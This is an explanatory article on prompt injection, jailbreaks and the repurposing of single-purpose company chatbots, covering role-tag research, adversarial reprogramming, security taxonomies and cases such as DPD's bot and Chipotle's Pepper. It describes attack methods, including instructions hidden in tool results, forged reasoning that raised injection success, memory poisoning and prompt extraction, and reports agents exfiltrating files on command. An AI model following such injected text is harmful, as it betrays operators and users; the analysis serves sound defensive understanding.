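# Prompt injection and jailbreaks that turn single-purpose AI agents into general text generators

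## Scoped agents, prompt injection and jailbreaks

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece and adding it. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models to follow instructions on almost any subject, and other businesses rent them for narrow work like tracking parcels or answering questions about a menu. A scoped agent is a language model deployed for one stated job, with or without tools. Its operator is the company or person who deploys it, sets its job and pays for its use.

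Giving an agent a single job does not remove the underlying model's other abilities. A restaurant's support assistant may run on a model that can also write software or draft an essay, and users sometimes get it to do that work. Getting a scoped agent to do work outside its stated job is called repurposing. Sometimes users can do this just by asking. When they use a trick, it is usually called prompt injection or jailbreaking, terms that people often use interchangeably even though they describe different failures.

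### How an operator builds a scoped agent

Marlow's, an invented pizza chain, wants an assistant on its website. It rents a general model rather than training its own, and writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation in the model's input. In the prompt, Marlow's tells the model to help customers with the menu, opening hours, orders and refunds, to keep a friendly tone, and to decline everything else. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, built 21 test agents in much this way. Each system prompt contained a primary role, lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, rules for resisting manipulation, a stock reply for out-of-scope requests and a few worked examples.

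Marlow's then connects the model to other software. A search function fetches passages from the menu, the refund policy and customer reviews. Two tools let the model look up orders and issue refunds of up to $30. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request that the other software carries out.

Suppose a customer writes that her pizza arrived cold and she wants her money back. Marlow's software adds her message after the system prompt and sends both to the model. The model responds with a tool call to look up her order. The software runs the lookup, appends the relevant passage of the refund policy and the order record, which includes a free-text note from the courier, and sends everything back to the model. The model can now write a reply or call the refund tool. Its input contains text from Marlow's, the customer and a courier who works for a different company, but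 only Marlow's is supposed to set the assistant's job.

All of this text reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the units of text (often parts of words) that models process and providers charge for. Markers called role tags divide the sequence into system prompt, user message, tool result and the model's own output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the ranking these tags are meant to convey, in which system prompts take priority over user messages and tool results are treated as information rather than instructions. But the model has to learn this ranking in training. In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C wrote that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, and only predict the next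 token from everything before it.

Ye and colleagues tried to measure how much the tags matter inside the models. They wrapped identical web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the text never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and looked at passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning. The average probability that the classifier assigned to these passages being reasoning was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags. The classification therefore depended almost entirely on the style of the writing rather than on the tags.

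The same measure also correlated with attack success, which adds to the limited evidence from one gardening conversation. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. In a separate experiment, the researchers rephrased injected text to remove its characteristic style while keeping its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This drop is good evidence that the link is more than a correlation.

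### Where the term came from

In 2022 developers built products on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, by adding a customer's text to the end of their own instructions. On 11 September that year, Riley Goodside posted an example that instructed GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text was an order to ignore those instructions and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

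A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison proposed calling the problem "prompt injection". He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and careless software runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never executes the data. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on current architectures. David C came to a similar view, warning that developers who treat the two attacks as alike will expect a complete fix that may never arrive.

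The AI security startup Preamble noticed the flaw before Goodside and Willison did. By its own account, *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble made the report public on 22 September, after Goodside's posts. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, an article for the security firm NCC Group, also credits the initial report to Jon Cefalu, Preamble's co-founder. Willison (2025) credits the term "prompt injection" to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had already used it on 13 May 2022.

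### Injection, jailbreak and off-topic use

Prompt injection is input text that the model follows as an instruction against the operator's intent. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it is in material the agent reads, such as the courier's note. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content it is supposed to refuse under its safety training or rules. An out-of-scope request is one that the operator's rules exclude, whether or not it is harmful. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, call such requests off-topic and distinguish them from jailbreaks. Their example is a user asking a healthcare policy chatbot for Python code.

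Specialists disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), an entry in a software security foundation's list of top risks, classifies it as one, but Willison (2024) considers that a confusion. His test for prompt injection, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is whether someone else's untrusted text has been joined to a developer's trusted prompt.

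The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has treated jailbreaks both as a type of prompt injection and as a separate attack. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that an earlier edition of its taxonomy of attacks wrongly classed jailbreaks as injection. The later edition, NIST (2025), puts direct injection and jailbreaks under a wider heading, "direct prompting attacks", but also lists jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection. The two categories do overlap, which is easier to see in specific cases than in definitions.

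| What happens | Outside the operator's scope? | Against a safety rule? | What to call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks Marlow's assistant for a Python program and gets it | Yes | No | Off-topic use, and a direct injection in the broad sense |
| A customer gets instructions for making a poison from the same assistant by presenting them as fiction | Yes | Yes | Direct injection and jailbreak |
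| Someone gets the same instructions from a general chatbot with no operator's prompt | No scope to break | Yes | Jailbreak only |
| A courier's note causes the assistant to refund an order nobody complained about | Yes | Usually not | Indirect injection |
| A planted review causes the assistant to insult customers in racist terms | Yes | Yes | Indirect injection and jailbreak |

OWASP counts unintentional input as prompt injection, so the term covers the Python case, though it fits a little awkwardly because the customer may not have known the question was out of scope. Someone who knows the rules may instead send a disguised request, which is an out-of-scope request reworded to look like part of the agent's job. For example, they might present a programming problem as a step in ordering a pizza.

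### Why safety training does not stop a request for code

Model developers put a lot of work into training models to refuse harmful requests, but a request for a Python sorting program is not harmful. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, a model should obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe alternative. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a fairly small set of hard rules, mostly about catastrophic risk, physical harm and law-breaking, and a larger set of defaults that developers and users can change. Writing a sorting program breaks none of the hard rules on harm, and companies train these models to do this kind of work.

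Lei and colleagues picture the general safety rules as a wide circle and an agent's permitted scope as a much smaller region inside it. Requests that fall between the two are safe to answer, but the agent isn't permitted to answer them. Training can teach a model the general safety rules because they are roughly the same for every customer of the model. The permitted scope differs for each operator, and for Marlow's it is defined only by a few sentences in a system prompt.

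The model does have some grounds for declining the Python request. OpenAI also describes a "chain of command" in which a developer's instructions take priority over a user's, so a model that followed the document perfectly would decline. But this refusal has less support than refusing a customer who asks for poison, which safety training and the system prompt both support. Only the system prompt supports refusing to write code, and the model's training to be helpful favors writing it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document and that training can never cover every situation.

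In an early, mild example from September 2022, Google offered a chat with its LaMDA model that was supposed to stay on the subject of dogs. Willison (2022) relayed a user's report that the model would discuss something else as long as it could finish with a remark about dogs. Later reports describe Chipotle's support assistant similarly straying from customer support into code.

Operators also have trouble defining exactly what falls within an agent's scope. Chua and colleagues point out that "off-topic" loses its meaning as a system prompt becomes more open-ended. Even a narrow prompt leaves doubtful cases. If a customer asks Marlow's assistant how many pizzas to order for forty children, it has to do arithmetic that isn't on the menu, and refusing would make it less useful.

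### The user and the third party

Two kinds of people attack scoped agents, and they differ in what they can write, what they want and whom they harm.

The attacker may be the user, who can send messages and read the answers, a capability NIST calls "query access". Some users want a general-purpose model without paying for one. Others want text that mainstream chatbots refuse to write, and hope that a single-purpose assistant, such as a pizza company's, is guarded less carefully. They can rephrase and try again until something works. Most of the harm falls on the operator, which pays for the tokens and has its name on the output.

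The other attacker is a third party who never talks to the agent but can change documents, web pages or other material that it will read, which NIST calls "resource control". At Marlow's this could be the courier or anyone who can post a review. Greshake and colleagues describe attackers leaving text on a web page for a search to retrieve, emailing it to an assistant that processes mail, or tricking a user into copying and pasting it. The text may be invisible to a human reader. The victim is often the user, who asked an innocent question. The third party usually wants the agent to take an action or reveal something, rather than write free essays. The injected text can still replace the agent's task altogether, which researchers call goal hijacking.

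A measure that stops one attacker may not stop the other. A login and a daily message limit make Marlow's less useful as a source of free code, but they have no effect on a planted review. A guardrail (a check outside the main model that screens its inputs or outputs) will miss the courier's note if it screens only what customers type. Greshake and colleagues found that in some systems of early 2023, retrieved text bypassed the filters on user input. Removing the refund tool limits what a courier can steal but doesn't stop a customer from getting a Python program, which requires no tool. David C recommends that a model processing text from some party drop to that party's privileges. This would stop a stranger's review from triggering a refund, but it wouldn't prevent a customer from getting homework done, because writing text requires no special privilege.

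### What an operator can lose

The most direct loss is money. Suppose Marlow's pays $10 per million output tokens, and writing a program takes 2,000 tokens. One stray request then costs only two cents, but a script that sends 100,000 a day costs $2,000 a day, not counting input tokens. Third parties can run up the bill too. NIST describes short planted instructions that make a model do long, pointless tasks before it answers, which also slows the service for everyone else.

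Prompt injection can quickly damage a company's reputation. In September 2022 a recruitment startup released remoteli.io, a Twitter bot built on GPT-3 that replied to any mention of remote work. Willison recorded that users put new instructions for the bot in their tweets, and one got it to say it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

Legal exposure is harder to judge. Chua and colleagues worry about agents that stray into medical or legal advice. Lei and colleagues cite Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable in 2024 after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares. The case suggests that a company can be answerable for what its agent writes. But the passenger had asked an ordinary question without injecting anything, so the tribunal did not rule on text that a user deliberately manipulated an agent into writing.

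Any data in the model's input or within reach of its tools is at risk. This includes the system prompt, which some companies regard as a trade secret. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. Retrieved documents can leak in the same way, and so can order records if the lookup tool accepts any order number.

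Losing control of the tools is potentially the worst of these losses, and its severity depends almost entirely on choices the operator made beforehand. David C suggests assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. An assistant that only answers questions about pizza toppings would give the attacker no tools to use, while Marlow's agent would let the attacker trigger payments of $30 at a time.

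## Why a language model can be given a new task and a classifier usually cannot

Before language models, Marlow's might have handled customer messages with a classifier, a program trained to assign each input to one of a fixed list of categories. It could have sorted messages into twelve topics, such as refunds and opening hours, and the website would have shown a prewritten answer for each. A customer who asked for a Python program would have received one of the twelve answers, however they worded the request, because no part of the system could write code.

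People can still attack a classifier. The field that studies such attacks is called adversarial machine learning, and NIST divides its taxonomy of them into "predictive AI", which includes classifiers, and "generative AI", which includes language models. These are the main attacks on predictive systems:

| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input to a finished model | A wrong prediction, such as a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign |
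| Poisoning | Adds or changes training examples | A model that fails generally, or only on inputs the attacker chooses |
| Model extraction | Sends queries and studies the answers | Details of the model's design or parameters, which help in copying it |
| Inference about training data | Sends queries and studies the answers | Private facts, such as whether a person's record was in the training data |

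An attacker who succeeds at any of these attacks has damaged the classifier, copied it or learned something from it, but the classifier still does only the job it was trained for.

### What a language-model agent adds

Marlow's configures its assistant in ordinary English, and customers write to it in ordinary English too, so anyone who can describe a task can try to assign it. The assistant's output is also open-ended, so a customer could use it to get an essay or free code as easily as a refund policy.

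Other features matter more to third parties. A survey of jailbreaks on agents by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) lists five routes by which hostile text can enter: user prompts, retrieved content, memory, tool outputs and messages from other agents. Memory allows a delay between the attack and its effect. In the survey's description of an attack called MINJA, the attacker sends only ordinary queries, but the agent stores some of the injected content and retrieves it in a later interaction. If Marlow's assistant reused its notes across customers, text planted by one customer could change an answer given to another days later.

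Injected text can make an agent with tools take actions as well as write text, and checking the agent's final reply may not reveal those actions. Mia and colleagues tested nine jailbreak attacks on agents built on two small open models and found that an agent's planning, memory and tool use could remain unsafe even when a defence had successfully filtered its final response.

### Adversarial reprogramming

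*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) showed how to give a classifier a new task, years before the first prompt injections. The researchers took six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled categories, and made them count squares, read handwritten digits, and sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. They changed only the images they fed in, not the networks themselves.

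To make a network read digits, the attacker places a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a digit in the centre of a much larger image and fills the surrounding frame with a coloured pattern, the "adversarial program", which is the same for every digit. The attacker also decides in advance which ImageNet label stands for each answer. In the square-counting task, for example, "white shark" stood for three squares and "ostrich" for ten. The network classifies the framed image as usual, and the attacker translates the label back into a number.

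The hard part is finding the pattern. Elsayed and colleagues write the full input as

X_adv = X̃ + P, where P = tanh(W ⊙ M).

Here X̃ is the small picture placed on a blank image of full size, and W is a grid of adjustable numbers, three for each pixel. M is a mask that keeps the pattern out of the centre, and the tanh function keeps each value between −1 and 1, the networks' input range. For a 299-by-299 image, W contains about 268,000 numbers. The attacker runs labelled examples through the network and measures the probability it gives to the label that stands for the right answer. The attacker then uses the network's parameters to calculate a small change to W that should raise that probability, applies it, and repeats the process.

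The reprogrammed networks counted squares with 97.6% to almost 100% accuracy and read unfamiliar digits with 95% to 97.5% accuracy. They did worse on CIFAR-10, with 59% to 69% accuracy, which Elsayed and colleagues compare to that of a typical fully connected network, a simpler design.

The networks could still read digits with about 97% accuracy after the researchers scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way. Scrambling destroyed any resemblance between digits and photographs, so the networks did not depend on it. Their training did matter. Of six networks with random weights, five reached only 10% to 45% on digits, where guessing would get about 10%, although the sixth reached 93%. Adversarial training, which hardens a network against evasion by adding manipulated images to the training data, made almost no difference. This is probably in part because it prepares a network for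 small changes to an image, whereas an adversarial program can be large.

Some classifiers cannot be reprogrammed like this at all. A linear model multiplies each part of its input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the input consists of data x and a program θ, the output is

v_x · x + v_θ · θ.

The second term does not depend on the data, so the program can push the model toward one answer but cannot change how the model processes x. A simple spam filter that adds up a score for each word works this way. An attacker could bias its verdicts but not make it count squares.

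### A trained pattern and a typed sentence

Elsayed and colleagues needed full access to each network's parameters, labelled examples of the new task, and four to eight graphics processors. They trained a separate pattern for every combination of network and task, each for 60,000 to 300,000 steps. For CIFAR-10 on one network, Inception V3, six processors each handled 50 images per step for 300,000 steps, or 90 million image presentations. An attacker with those resources could train their own digit classifier instead. Reprogramming helps the attacker after training, when the victim's network does nearly all the computing for each new image.

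A customer can ask Marlow's assistant for a Python program in a sentence of perhaps fifteen tokens, without adding parameters, training the model or supplying labelled examples. If the request works, the reply arrives in seconds, and the customer can request a different task with another sentence.

A later definition helps to explain the difference. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) describes a network that performs a task F and an attacker who wants a task G. The attacker looks for two conversions, h_in and h_out, such that

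G ≈ h_out ∘ F ∘ h_in.

The attacker converts their input into something the network accepts (h_in), lets the network do its usual job (F), and converts the result into the answer they wanted (h_out). With an image classifier, finding h_in took many training steps. With a language model, F is already something like "respond to this written request", which includes requests to write a program. Typing the request serves as h_in, and reading the reply serves as h_out.

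Elsayed and colleagues warned that attackers might turn AI assistants into spies or spam bots, or steal computation from public services, for example by making a photo service solve the puzzles that keep out spam accounts. They also suggested that attackers might find inputs that trigger simple operations in recurrent networks, which process sequences, and combine those operations into arbitrary programs. Language models make that search unnecessary for most purposes because they accept requests in English.

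Researchers have since extended reprogramming to other tasks. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* mentions ImageNet networks repurposed to classify DNA sequences and to sort texts by sentiment and topic. In a related attack called model hijacking, the attacker poisons the training data so that the finished model performs a hidden second task. Both attacks take technical skill and preparation, and the result is usually another classifier.

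### How much a reply can carry

A reprogrammed classifier can also convey very little information in each answer. If it returns one of 1,000 labels, each query yields at most log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. The digit task uses only ten of those labels, which limits each answer to about 3.3 bits.

A language model picks each token of its reply from a vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so a 500-token reply can carry up to about 8,300 bits. An attacker would need more than 830 queries to the classifier to get the same capacity, and a way to turn the resulting list of animals and household objects into useful text.

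Both figures are upper limits for the outputs they count. Real replies carry far less information because most sequences of 500 tokens are nonsense. A classifier reveals more than 10 bits if it also outputs its confidence in each label. Neither figure measures harm. A harmless poem might take 8,300 bits, but one bit is enough to reveal whether a patient's record was in a hospital's training data, and a tool call that pays out $30 at Marlow's takes only a few dozen tokens.

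### Instructions and data

Customers ask Marlow's assistant to write code because it can, but Marlow's has told it to decline. The most common explanation for why such rules fail is that nothing separates instructions from data.

David C compares prompt injection with older flaws such as SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows. In all of them, a system runs material it should have treated as data. In his example, a recruitment system uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve the application.

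Engineers fixed the older flaws by restoring the separation between instructions and data, as parameterised queries do for SQL. Some ARM processors do something similar in hardware by tagging regions of memory with their purpose and enforcing the tags. A language model has no separate mechanism for processing instructions that engineers could isolate in this way.

For this reason David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the confusion less likely and less damaging. Filters that block known phrases won't solve the problem, because attackers can endlessly reword an instruction. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list gives a similar diagnosis, according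 to Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*.

The comparison with SQL injection fits the courier's note at Marlow's, which the assistant should treat purely as data. It doesn't really fit repurposing by the customer who wants Python, because customers are supposed to give the assistant instructions, such as "refund my order". Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would let the customer's request through. The assistant would still have to judge whether the request belongs to its job, which depends on what the request means rather than where it came from.

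### Role confusion

The experiments on role tags by Ye and colleagues also bear on how models resist some injections. The researchers distinguish two possibilities. A model might recognise that a command sits in a web page and ignore it for that reason, which should work however the command is worded. Or it might have learned that certain requests, such as uploading a file of passwords, are typical of attacks, which would leave it exposed to unfamiliar ones.

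Researchers gave an agent access to a computer containing a file of secrets and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained a hidden command, written as if it came from the user, to send the file to an outside server. Most of the models they tested followed the command 0% to 2% of the time, though gpt-oss-20b followed it 26% of the time. When the researchers added a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that it should comply, the attack succeeded 56% to 70% of the time on every model.

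The result suggests that the models had learned to spot a familiar attack, not to ignore commands because they come from a web page. If they had been ignoring the command because of its source, more text from the same page should not have changed much. In a parallel test on harmful chat requests, the forged reasoning worked about as well with an absurd argument (60%) as with a plausible one (63%), so the models do not seem to have been judging the argument on its merits.

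The confusion also extends beyond reasoning. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and put the user's words inside the tags for tool results. In four open models, their classifier still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role less than 20%. Stating in the injected text that it came from the user also shifted the model's internal representation toward the user role.

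Ye and colleagues found that the classifier's probability that a passage was system text fell steadily the further the passage was from the start of the input, and that inserting extra system tags had no effect. They offer this as an explanation for earlier evidence that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. Rules that an operator keeps adding to the end of a long prompt may therefore each have less effect.

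### Whether the flaw is permanent

The role confusion study doesn't settle whether future models could avoid this flaw, though some people conclude that no one will ever be able to remove it. Willison (2026) read the study as confirming that models cannot reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input, which is a fair description of the models tested. Ye and colleagues measured internal roles in four models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and they list clean separation between roles as an open research question.

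The method gives some reason for optimism, because the classifier could learn to recover the role tags only if the models encoded them. Different training or architecture might give the tags more weight relative to style.

Theory does not settle the question either. NIST points out that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the security proofs that some modern cryptography has, and that researchers have begun to prove limits on how well common mitigations can work. These limits do not prove that every possible model must confuse instructions with data. David C writes only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

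A more practical reply is that operators need a reliable boundary, not a perfect one, and that developers can build it by training models to rank instructions by source. The 0% to 2% success rates for ordinary injections show that developers have made progress against familiar attacks.

Willison objects that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade", because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also switch methods, as the jump to 56% or more with forged reasoning shows. Ye and colleagues argue that a model taught to recognise suspicious requests must also be suspicious of the same requests when they come from the legitimate user.

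How reliable the assistant must be depends on how much harm a failure does. A customer who gets a Python program out of Marlow's once in fifty attempts has cost the company a few cents, and training could plausibly make this rare enough to ignore. A courier whose notes trigger a refund once in fifty deliveries has a steady income. The flaw has not been proven permanent, but nobody currently has a guaranteed fix, so Marlow's should not let the text its assistant reads determine who gets paid. David C goes further and suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

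### How NIST and OWASP classify repurposing

NIST and OWASP both cover repurposing, but neither gives it a category of its own. NIST groups attacks on predictive AI by three objectives: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. For generative AI it adds a fourth, misuse violations, and its index lists prompt injection as the only attack with that objective.

Getting a pizza assistant to write code is probably closer to an integrity violation than to misuse. Cisco, which employs one of the taxonomy's authors, says that misuse violations repurpose a model's capabilities to create harmful content, and a sorting program is harmless. NIST defines an integrity violation, for predictive systems, as deliberate interference that makes a system misperform against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. Its index lists prompt injection under integrity,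 availability and privacy.

OWASP's 2025 definition of prompt injection fits more easily because it covers any user prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output in "unintended ways", whether or not it causes harm. The resulting bill comes under a separate entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which covers applications that let users run excessive and uncontrolled queries. These can cause financial losses and slow the service for others.

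OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August 2026. SC Media reported that prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, and Invicti notes that the entry now centres on cost asymmetry. That term fits the case where a user writes one sentence and the operator pays for 2,000 tokens.

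The rankings are weak evidence of how much damage each risk has caused. According to Superblocks, 75% of the ranking was based on practitioners' opinions and 25% on 6,639 recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that relatively few of the recorded incidents involved prompt injection, so it ranks first more because of expert judgement than because of those incidents.

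OWASP has a separate list of risks for agentic applications, where a model has tools, memory and some autonomy. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists "Agent Goal Hijack" first and has another entry for poisoned memory and context. LatticeFlow AI, which has turned the list into a set of tests, describes goal hijacking as manipulation of an agent's "objectives, task selection, or decision pathways". Repurposing does manipulate task selection, but the description also refers to autonomous, multi-step behaviour and to outcomes such as stolen data and financial loss. The courier's note that triggers a refund fits this description well, while a customer who talks the assistant into writing a program fits the language-model list better.

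Academic definitions of a jailbreak can exclude customers who repurpose a company's assistant. Mia and colleagues count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy, and exclude injections that merely redirect an authorised task. Getting a pizza assistant to write harmless Python would probably not qualify as one of the 116 attacks in their taxonomy.

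## Reported cases of company chatbots used as general text generators

Companies rarely announce that a customer has gotten their chatbot to write code, so most public cases began as screenshots on social media. Screenshots are easy to fake, but a case is more credible when the company admits the fault or a journalist gets the same result, as has happened in several cases.

### Early pranks

The earliest well-known case is remoteli.io, a remote-work bot that followed instructions in strangers' tweets in September 2022. The case is unusually well documented for a prank because the bot replied publicly from its own account, which also let other people see what to type.

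Website chatbots answer in private, so evidence of later cases depends more on what users choose to post. On 17 December 2023, Chris Bakke, a former X employee, posted that he had bought a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 after getting a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to the price. According to CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), which collects several such incidents, the dealership did not honour the agreement.

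Two days after Bakke's post, Marketing Brew's *social media trends wrap it up and put a bow on it* (2023) reported that multiple people had been toying with brands' automated accounts that week. Visitors could apparently get website chatbots that ran on ChatGPT to write code. This is closer to repurposing than the far more famous $1 car, because the code has nothing to do with the company's work. Bakke got the dealership's bot to say something absurd, but about the price of a car, which is a topic it was supposed to discuss. Marketing Brew relayed social media posts and did not test the bots, so its report is better evidence of when people started doing this than of how well it worked.

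In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel company DPD, could not get a useful answer from its support bot or easily reach a person. Beauchamp asked the bot to swear and to write a poem about how terrible DPD was, and it did both. DPD quickly changed the bot and blamed a faulty system update, which nearly confirms that the exchange was real. If DPD's explanation is right, a routine software change removed whatever had restricted the bot to customer support.

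Neither Bakke nor Beauchamp got anything of practical use. They embarrassed the company, and the joke depended on other people seeing it.

### Gap, Glean and AutoRabit

Many companies buy their chatbots from specialist suppliers such as Sierra, a startup valued at $10 billion, whose software runs a chatbot on Gap's website. In *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, Kevin McLaughlin and Aaron Holmes of The Information reported that Sierra apologised to Gap after a "bad actor" got the bot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. The apology makes this case hard to doubt, since Sierra had good reason to dispute the story if it could.

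One of the reporters then tried the chatbots of two other technology companies. The bot from Glean, which sells AI search software, recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a party of about 20 people. It also responded to requests for medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt. The bot from AutoRabit, which helps software developers manage their code, answered a question about psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, by suggesting a smaller dose for first-time users.

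The reporter seems to have got these answers just by asking. Blaming a bad actor may be fair in Gap's case, but it can't explain why Glean's and AutoRabit's bots answered plain questions about vodka and drugs. An outsider who sees only the answers can't tell whether the companies had told their bots to refuse such questions and the models failed to follow the instruction, or whether nobody had written one. If nobody had, the requests were not strictly out of scope and the fault lay with the operator.

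### Amazon's assistant

Amazon launched an AI shopping assistant called Rufus in its app and website in 2024. On 6 March 2026, an X user posted what they called a tip for using Anthropic's Claude for free through Amazon's customer support. Later that month, CX Foundation reported that Amazon still had not tightened the assistant's restrictions, and cited a new example from Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research.

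*AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), an article on CIO.com, a news site for technology managers, describes posts in which Amazon's bot wrote code to print the Fibonacci sequence and gave a complete recipe for spaghetti bolognese. CIO.com's journalists then got similar results themselves, so the evidence for this case is stronger than for most of the others, which rest on one user's screenshot.

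CX Foundation identifies the bot as Rufus, but the post on X and CIO.com refer to customer support or customer service, which may be a different assistant. Only the post claims that the bot ran on Claude. The recipe is a doubtful example of repurposing, because a shop that sells food might well want its assistant to suggest a dinner, whereas it has less obvious reason to want the Fibonacci sequence.

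### Chipotle's Pepper and ChipotlAI Max

The American burrito chain Chipotle launched a Facebook Messenger chatbot called Pepper in the summer of 2020 so that customers could place orders. Pepper later helped with customer support too. In a statement quoted by the Daily Dot, Chipotle said customers could pick from a list of common questions or ask their own.

In March 2026 people began posting images of Pepper answering programming questions. The most widely shared one showed it helping a customer with a linked list, a standard exercise for programming students, before taking a food order. nigelgutzmann's *Chipotlai Max* quotes a later project page that dates the posts to 12 and 13 March. CX Foundation credits a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, the chief executive of Docket, which sells tools for testing chatbots. Hooda therefore had a commercial reason to publicise the failure, though that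 doesn't make the post false.

Anyone who wanted code from Pepper originally had to type into Chipotle's chat window and copy out the answer. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported on 4 June 2026 that two developers had removed the need to do this. Maksim Soltan worked out how the chat window communicated with the service behind it, and wrote software that let other programs send requests to Pepper. Soltan called this "free inference via fast food". Inference means running a trained model to get output, which developers normally pay for through an account. Soltan's software was a new way to reach an existing service, although Gizmodo describes it as a new language model.

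Rob Dezendorf, a "creative technologist" in Brooklyn, took the idea further with ChipotlAI Max. He made it by copying OpenCode, a popular open-source coding tool, adding Chipotle's colours and setting Pepper, the chain's support bot, as the default model. Programmers could ask the tool for code, and it would pass their requests to Pepper, with Chipotle paying for the answers.

The project reached the forum Hacker News on 2 June. Latent Space's *Chipotlai Max* (2026) recorded 63 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Gizmodo counted 824 by the afternoon of 4 June. Stars resemble likes, so they show that people enjoyed the idea but don't show whether they ran the software. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that the project started as a joke and that Chipotle might have found it entertaining enough to propose a marketing collaboration.

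The project page also invited other developers to connect more companies' bots. *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) lists Home Depot, Sephora, Nordstrom and IKEA among the targets, but the list is not evidence that anyone got those bots to write code.

Several accounts of what Pepper could do, and when it stopped doing it, conflict:

| Date | Who gave the account | What they wrote about Pepper |
|---|---|---|
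| 24 March 2026 | CX Foundation | It answered coding questions, and Chipotle has since fixed this |
| 9 April 2026 | Chipotle, in an email to CIO.com | It "neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code" |
| 4 June 2026 | Gizmodo | It wrote Python, and Chipotle blocked outside access after ChipotlAI Max appeared |
| 5 June 2026 | The project page, quoted by Downes | It can write Python and is "still live" |

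In the same email, Chipotle called the viral post "Photoshopped". CIO.com asked the company why it believed this and what software Pepper did use, but got no answer. The apparent original poster did not reply to messages either.

The denial could be true. Pepper is more than two years older than ChatGPT, and both Gizmodo and the project page identify its software as Amelia, a conversation system from IPsoft. A support bot from 2020 would typically have chosen among prepared answers. If Pepper still worked that way, any image of it writing Python would have to be fake. The images could be genuine if Chipotle or its supplier had since added a language model. Chipotle has described Pepper as part of its "artificial intelligence suite", but companies use that phrase for both kinds of system.

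ChipotlAI Max is the best evidence against the denial. The project would have been pointless if the bot could only give prepared answers about burritos, and anyone could download the software and check. Chipotle's reaction also suggests the denial was wrong, although a company might block outside programs just to stop unwanted traffic. But Gizmodo does not report trying the software, and a joke project can collect hundreds of stars without many people running it.

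Chipotle may have been right that the most famous screenshot was faked, and other users may still have gotten real code from Pepper. Even then, the company's other claim, that Pepper cannot code at all, would still directly contradict Gizmodo's account.

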